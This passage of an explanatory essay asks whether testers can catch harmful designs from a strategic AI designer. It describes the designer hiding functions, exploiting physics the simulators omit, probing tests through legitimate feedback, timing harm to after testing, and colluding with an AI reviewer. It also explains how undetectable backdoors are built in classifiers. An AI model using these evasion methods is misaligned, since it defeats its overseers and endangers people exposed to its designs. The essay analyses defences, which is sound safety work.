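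The testers then add a second simulator, which catches 999 of every 1,000 false passes and never rejects a good design. Almost 10¹⁵ designs pass both simulators, and 10⁶ of them are harmful, so the risk from blind search falls to about one in a billion. A strategic designer, however, needs to find only one of the harmful designs.

How hard that is depends on what the designer knows. If it has studied only the first simulator, it can find a design that wrongly passes that one, but the design will probably fail in the second.

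| Designer | Chance of a harmful design passing the first simulator | Chance of it passing both |
|---|---|---|
| Blind search, indifferent to harm | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Strategic, knows only the first simulator | nearly certain | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Strategic, knows both simulators | nearly certain | nearly certain |

The entries for strategic designers assume that four of the five premises hold; the fifth, approval, depends on the simulators. They also assume that a design chosen to fool the first simulator is no more likely than any other design to fool the second.

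More simulators would help if their errors were unrelated. A third one as good as the second would leave about 1,000 harmful designs, a fourth about one, and a fifth probably none. But simulators often leave out the same effects. If 100,000 of the harmful designs depend on an effect missing from every available simulator, those designs will pass no matter how many simulators the testers use.

Blind search looks for high scores, so it does not really pick at random among the passing designs. This makes no difference if harmful designs score no better than others. But suppose scores follow a normal distribution, harmful designs score one standard deviation higher on average, and the search finds the best of all 10¹⁵ designs. The chance that this design is harmful then rises from one in a million to about 1 in 500. With an advantage of two standard deviations, it is about 60 percent, because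 harmful designs are common among the very best scores even though they are still one in a million overall. The second simulator would reduce the 60 percent to roughly 0.1 percent.

Sometimes the feature that raises a design's score also makes it dangerous. Suppose a simulator rewards a metal bracket for low weight but ignores fatigue, the slow cracking of metal under repeated loads. Thin brackets will score well and break early. A search for high scores will then produce dangerous brackets even with no intent to cause harm, and engineers will learn from the first few breakages what to add to the simulator.

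A hidden function unrelated to the task usually lowers the score slightly, because it uses some material or power. Blind search tends to remove such features, but a strategic designer can accept the lower score to keep them. A part that lowers the score and serves no stated purpose is therefore a clue for testers and deserves an explanation.

### Predicting physics without experiments

The well-known cases of blind search support the argument less than they seem to, because each search got feedback from the system it was exploiting. Thompson's search tested circuits on a real chip, and Sims's tested creatures in the faulty simulator. A designer that works only in a simulator gets no feedback about physics the simulator lacks, so it has to predict how that physics will affect the design.

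This objection is serious because Thompson and Layzell had the finished tone detector to study for months and still could not explain its timing. A designer without a laboratory would have to work out such a circuit in advance and get the harmful effect right on the first attempt, since a design that misbehaves in an unplanned way may only alert the testers.

Many of the omissions in simulators are documented, so an AI designer would not have to discover them by experiment. Engineers know that metal fatigues, that adjacent wires affect each other and that battery voltage drops under load. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky also argues that a system much more intelligent than people could learn from less evidence than they need. He gives no measurement of how much less, and reasoning can probably replace experiments more fully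 for some physical effects than for others.

A designer can know that an effect exists without knowing its size. The Michigan researchers' simulation was wrong by a factor of four about how long one version of their hidden circuit would hold its charge. A designer who wants a bracket to crack sometime between the end of testing and its tenth year in use could still succeed with an error that large, but a circuit that has to tell two tones apart by a stray capacitance could not tolerate it. The objection therefore rules out most delicate effects, at least for now, but is weaker against coarse ones such as fatigue and overheating.

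The reply has a limit too, because the testers can read the same documentation. Programs that calculate fatigue and heat are widely available, and a tester who runs them will find the bracket. The best opportunity for a deliberate false pass is an effect, such as the voltages in a processor, that engineers understand but cannot practically check everywhere, while the designer has to analyse only the part it uses.

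A designer could also get physical feedback legitimately. If a company builds a hundred designs and sends the designer the measurements, it has run a hundred experiments on the designer's behalf. The designer could add harmless features to some of those designs only to learn about the materials or the tests, much as the OpenAI agents left behind small programs to report on their scorer. Returning fewer measurements would make this harder, but it would also slow an honest designer's progress.

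### Is checking easier than designing?

The argument depends on the assumption that testers may fail to recognise a harmful design. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how often that would happen.

Yudkowsky argues that people cannot check the output of a sufficiently powerful AI, because it considers options they would not think of and its output acts on a world nobody fully understands. If people could follow all the effects of its plans in advance, he writes, it would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. For example, someone from the thirteenth century who saw a correct drawing of an air conditioner could not tell why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they have never heard of.

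He claims that people cannot safely check any AI output powerful enough to carry out what he calls a pivotal act, an action that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Most engineering is far less ambitious, so even if he is right, engineers may still be able to check a bracket or a solar collector.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth writes that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find it was bad in ways he had not noticed. Manufacturers have little incentive to fix faults that buyers don't know to look for. He expects the same from work that people delegate to AI. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a specification, helps less than it appears to, because writing down exactly what one wants can take as much work as writing the program.

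A commenter on the post reports the opposite, that learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever ideas. Neither the post nor the comment is based on a count of cases. Faults in household goods are also weak evidence about deliberate harm, since a buyer who overlooks a noisy fan might still notice a fire.

Paul Christiano, the researcher whose views Wentworth was discussing, thinks that evaluating work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. Many people can recognise a good scientific paper that they could not have written, and testing a computer chip is much easier than building one. Wentworth countered with the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Christiano replied that a checker does not have to decide every case. If it isn't clear whether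 a program stops, the checker can ask for a simpler one.

Christiano also argues that an expert may take weeks to find a security hole, but others can usually confirm it quickly once someone points it out. AI systems could therefore search for flaws while people judge what they report. Wentworth answers that a hostile designer looks for the flaws that the checker will miss. If such flaws were common, people would mostly not know about them, so the lack of known examples proves little. Christiano suggests looking for flaws that take 10 or 100 hours to confirm, which would at least show whether the difficulty grows.

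For physical designs, much of this disagreement comes from the difference between confirming a suspected flaw and establishing that a design has no harmful behaviour. Confirming a flaw is often easy, because an engineer who suspects two wires can simulate those two in detail. To rule out all harmful behaviour, the engineer has to consider every part, condition and physical effect. Testers can avoid some of that work by sending back designs that look strange, but if a design that passes the simulator and fails in reality is made entirely of familiar parts, they have no reason to ask for a simpler version.

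Christiano's position is more convincing when testers can insist on familiar designs and settle disputes with a physical test. His remedies are less useful when the design has no precedent or the test is too dangerous, and the warnings from Wentworth and Yudkowsky are more convincing in those cases.

AI reviewers are not yet reliable enough to settle the question, and people have to spend time rejecting their false claims. In *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026), a model examined 32 hardware modules, five of which had no vulnerabilities. It reported at least one vulnerability in each of the five, often because the module lacked a security feature it did not need. The model also wrote some tests that counted intended behaviour as a fault, then treated the failed tests as proof of a weakness.

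AI-written tests can also miss real faults. *Trust, but Validate the Instrument* (2026) explains that such a test may run correctly and exercise most of a chip design, yet never supply the input that would reveal a security violation, or never check for the violation. The study evaluates each test by running it on one correct design and four altered versions with hidden faults. Testers of physical designs could check their own procedures in a similar way, by planting known false passes. This would measure how well the procedures catch the kinds of flaws the testers had thought of.

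If the designer and the reviewer are both AI systems, they might also cooperate. Yudkowsky imagines one system that designs tiny machines and another that checks them, each with its own secret goal. The reviewer approves the design in return for a share of what the designer gains. Yudkowsky thinks both systems would need to reason reliably about each other's code, which he says systems of human-level intelligence couldn't do.

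### A theorem about undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that checking can fail completely in one setting. Its example is a bank that pays another company to train a program for approving loans. The bank can test the program on past applications, but the company has built in a backdoor, a hidden way to change the program's decision on any application by altering a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

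Formally, an honest training procedure produces a classifier h, which assigns −1 or 1 to every input. The dishonest procedure produces another classifier, g, together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ such that

g(x′) = −g(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish g from h. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

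The researchers prove two main results, one of which assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, although nobody has proved it. Under this assumption, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to a classifier produced by any training procedure, and nobody who can only run the classifier can detect it.

The construction uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered classifier checks part of each input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. Ordinary inputs practically never contain one, so the classifier behaves normally on them. Someone who reads the program might see that it verifies signatures, but still could not produce an input that triggers the change.

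The other result holds even if the tester can read every number in the classifier and all the training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, and it applies to a particular training method called random Fourier features. A classifier of this kind calculates

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where the training procedure draws the lists of numbers gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest trainer draws each gᵢ so that its product with a secret key k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the sign of the sum. Telling these lists from honestly drawn ones would require solving the lattice problem.

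According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), this second result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and it was not tried on any real architecture. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that the 2022 paper did not establish how much power the key provides. For the lattice construction, someone without the key can efficiently do better than someone with it.

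Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for some deep networks. The altered and honest networks are so statistically similar that even unlimited computing power would barely help tell them apart. Their backdoor makes pairs of very different inputs produce almost the same output, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody without the key can find such pairs efficiently. The result requires the network's first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.

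These theorems concern backdoors that someone activates later with a special input, so none applies directly to a bracket or an engine. A bracket receives only loads and weather, not a secret key. If ordinary use triggers the harm, testers who imitate ordinary use for long enough have a chance of triggering it too.

The proofs also depend on randomness. An honest trainer would have filled the network with random numbers, so carefully chosen numbers that look random attract no suspicion. Most dimensions of a bracket have a reason, and an engineer can ask for it. Testers can also cut a physical object open, weigh it or heat it. But nobody can calculate exactly what it will do, as testers can for a neural network on any given input.

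The theorems do apply to software inside a product if the software meets their assumptions. A neural network that controls a machine could contain a signature-based backdoor, and even a perfect simulation of the machine would not reveal the backdoor unless testers happened to supply a valid signature.

### Defences that assume bad intent

An undisclosed simulator limits what the designer knows about the test. In the numerical example, it catches a designer that has studied only the public simulator 999 times out of 1,000. This is a strong defence if the testers investigate every design it catches. If they only send the design back for revision, the designer can try again, and over 1,000 independent attempts the chance that at least one harmful design passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. But one rejected design does not prove intent, because blind search also produces false passes.

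The hidden test becomes less secret with use, because every verdict reveals something about it. The second simulator also needs to omit different physical effects than the first. Having different authors or different settings, as in domain randomization, is not enough.

Restricting what an AI designer can build leaves less room for hidden functions. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), which argues for automating processor design, proposes that AI systems assemble processors from components that engineers have already verified. Only the connections between components would then be new. The paper suggests that such designs may even be easier to verify than human ones, because they are more regular and contain fewer clever but fragile tricks.

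This would probably rule out anything like Thompson's circuit. It would be less effective against interactions between components that each work correctly, such as when heat from one changes the timing of its neighbour. Testers can concentrate on those interactions, which is a much smaller job than examining everything. The drawback is lower performance, since *Academia x Industry* predicts that looser rules would let AI agents find circuits that no human engineer would have thought of.

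Testers can also demand an explanation of the design. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* calls for each generated mechanism to come with reasons that engineers can examine, and *Academia x Industry* recommends summaries that justify unfamiliar patterns. A checkable explanation helps show that a design will do its job, but it can be true and still omit something. The Michigan group's processor, for example, ran ordinary programs correctly, for the reasons its original designers would have given.

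*virtual models of virtual ais in virtual worlds*, a post about controlling AI systems, makes this point in general terms, arguing that people need to make sure a solution works only in the way they think it does. It proposes that the AI solve its task in a virtual world very different from the real one, so that its solution is less likely to contain a hidden real-world effect. The drawback for physical engineering is that a design made for a very different world may not work in this one.

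A better explanation would account for every part. Testers could remove or replace any part that has no stated purpose and see whether the design still works, much as Thompson clamped the cells of his circuit one at a time. This test would miss a part that has both a useful function and a harmful one.

Independent redesign goes further by discarding the original details. A second team receives the requirements and the basic idea, then chooses its own dimensions, materials and layout. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) is the closest theoretical work. It describes how to remove backdoors from machine learning models without detecting them, and compares this to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

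They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels u. Each of the three answers has about a 15 percent chance of error, so all three are right at least 55 percent of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs are faulty.

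The method works because addition has a known structure. The proofs in the paper likewise assume that the correct answers lie close to certain kinds of mathematical function, such as linear ones. Physical design has no equivalent theorem. A redesign should remove harm that depends on particular dimensions or on one unusual part, but if the basic idea is harmful, the second team will copy the harm too. Redesign also has to take less work than starting from scratch, or the first designer has contributed little.

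A defence that takes less work is to change only the details of a design that supposedly don't matter. For example, testers could shift its dimensions by small random amounts, which would disrupt a hidden function that needs exact values. The 2022 paper on backdoors examines a similar defence, which adds random noise to a classifier's inputs. According to the paper, someone who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a backdoor that survives it. A designer who knows the range of the shifts could likewise prepare a hidden function that survives them.

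Physical tests, unlike simulators, include the physics that everyone forgot. Engineers might test a single part first, then a small version at low power in an isolated place, and only then build the full product. If harm occurs at random with the same probability in every trial, 300 trials without harm make a probability above 1 percent unlikely, because at 1 percent the chance of no harm in 300 trials is only about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰).

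That calculation fails if the harm is not random. A strategic designer could choose an effect that appears only at full size, after several years or in response to a rare signal. An AI system that recognises tests might also know roughly when they end. Accelerated ageing, surprise inspections of products in use and a slow rollout would make such timing harder. They would also limit how many people are exposed before someone notices the problem.

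### When the test itself is dangerous

Staged testing relies on the early stages doing little damage even if the design is harmful. Yudkowsky's central worry is that this fails when an AI can design a nanosystem, a collection of molecular machines that might copy themselves and spread. If the first working version escapes and kills everyone, nobody learns from the test. He calls this the "first critical try" and argues that most of the danger comes from having to succeed without the retries that science normally depends on.

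The scenario requires that such machines are possible and that an AI could design them with very little experimentation. The objection about missing feedback is strongest on the second point. But the problem does not depend on nanotechnology. A modified virus that spreads more easily than its designers predicted could also do its damage during the test.

The expected toll of a test must be calculated differently for blind search and strategic design. Suppose a failed test would kill a million people. If blind search produced the design and one passing design in a million is harmful, the expected toll is one death per test. If the designer may be strategic, that rate no longer applies, and the expected toll depends on the probability that the designer wants the harm and has managed to conceal it. If that probability is 1 percent, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths.

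Testers can reduce the risk by building only parts that cannot do the harm, such as virus components that cannot reproduce. But this does not test anything that appears only when the parts are combined. If the danger comes from the combination, testers have to decide using only simulation and inspection, or refuse to build the design and ask for one they can test safely, even if it performs worse.
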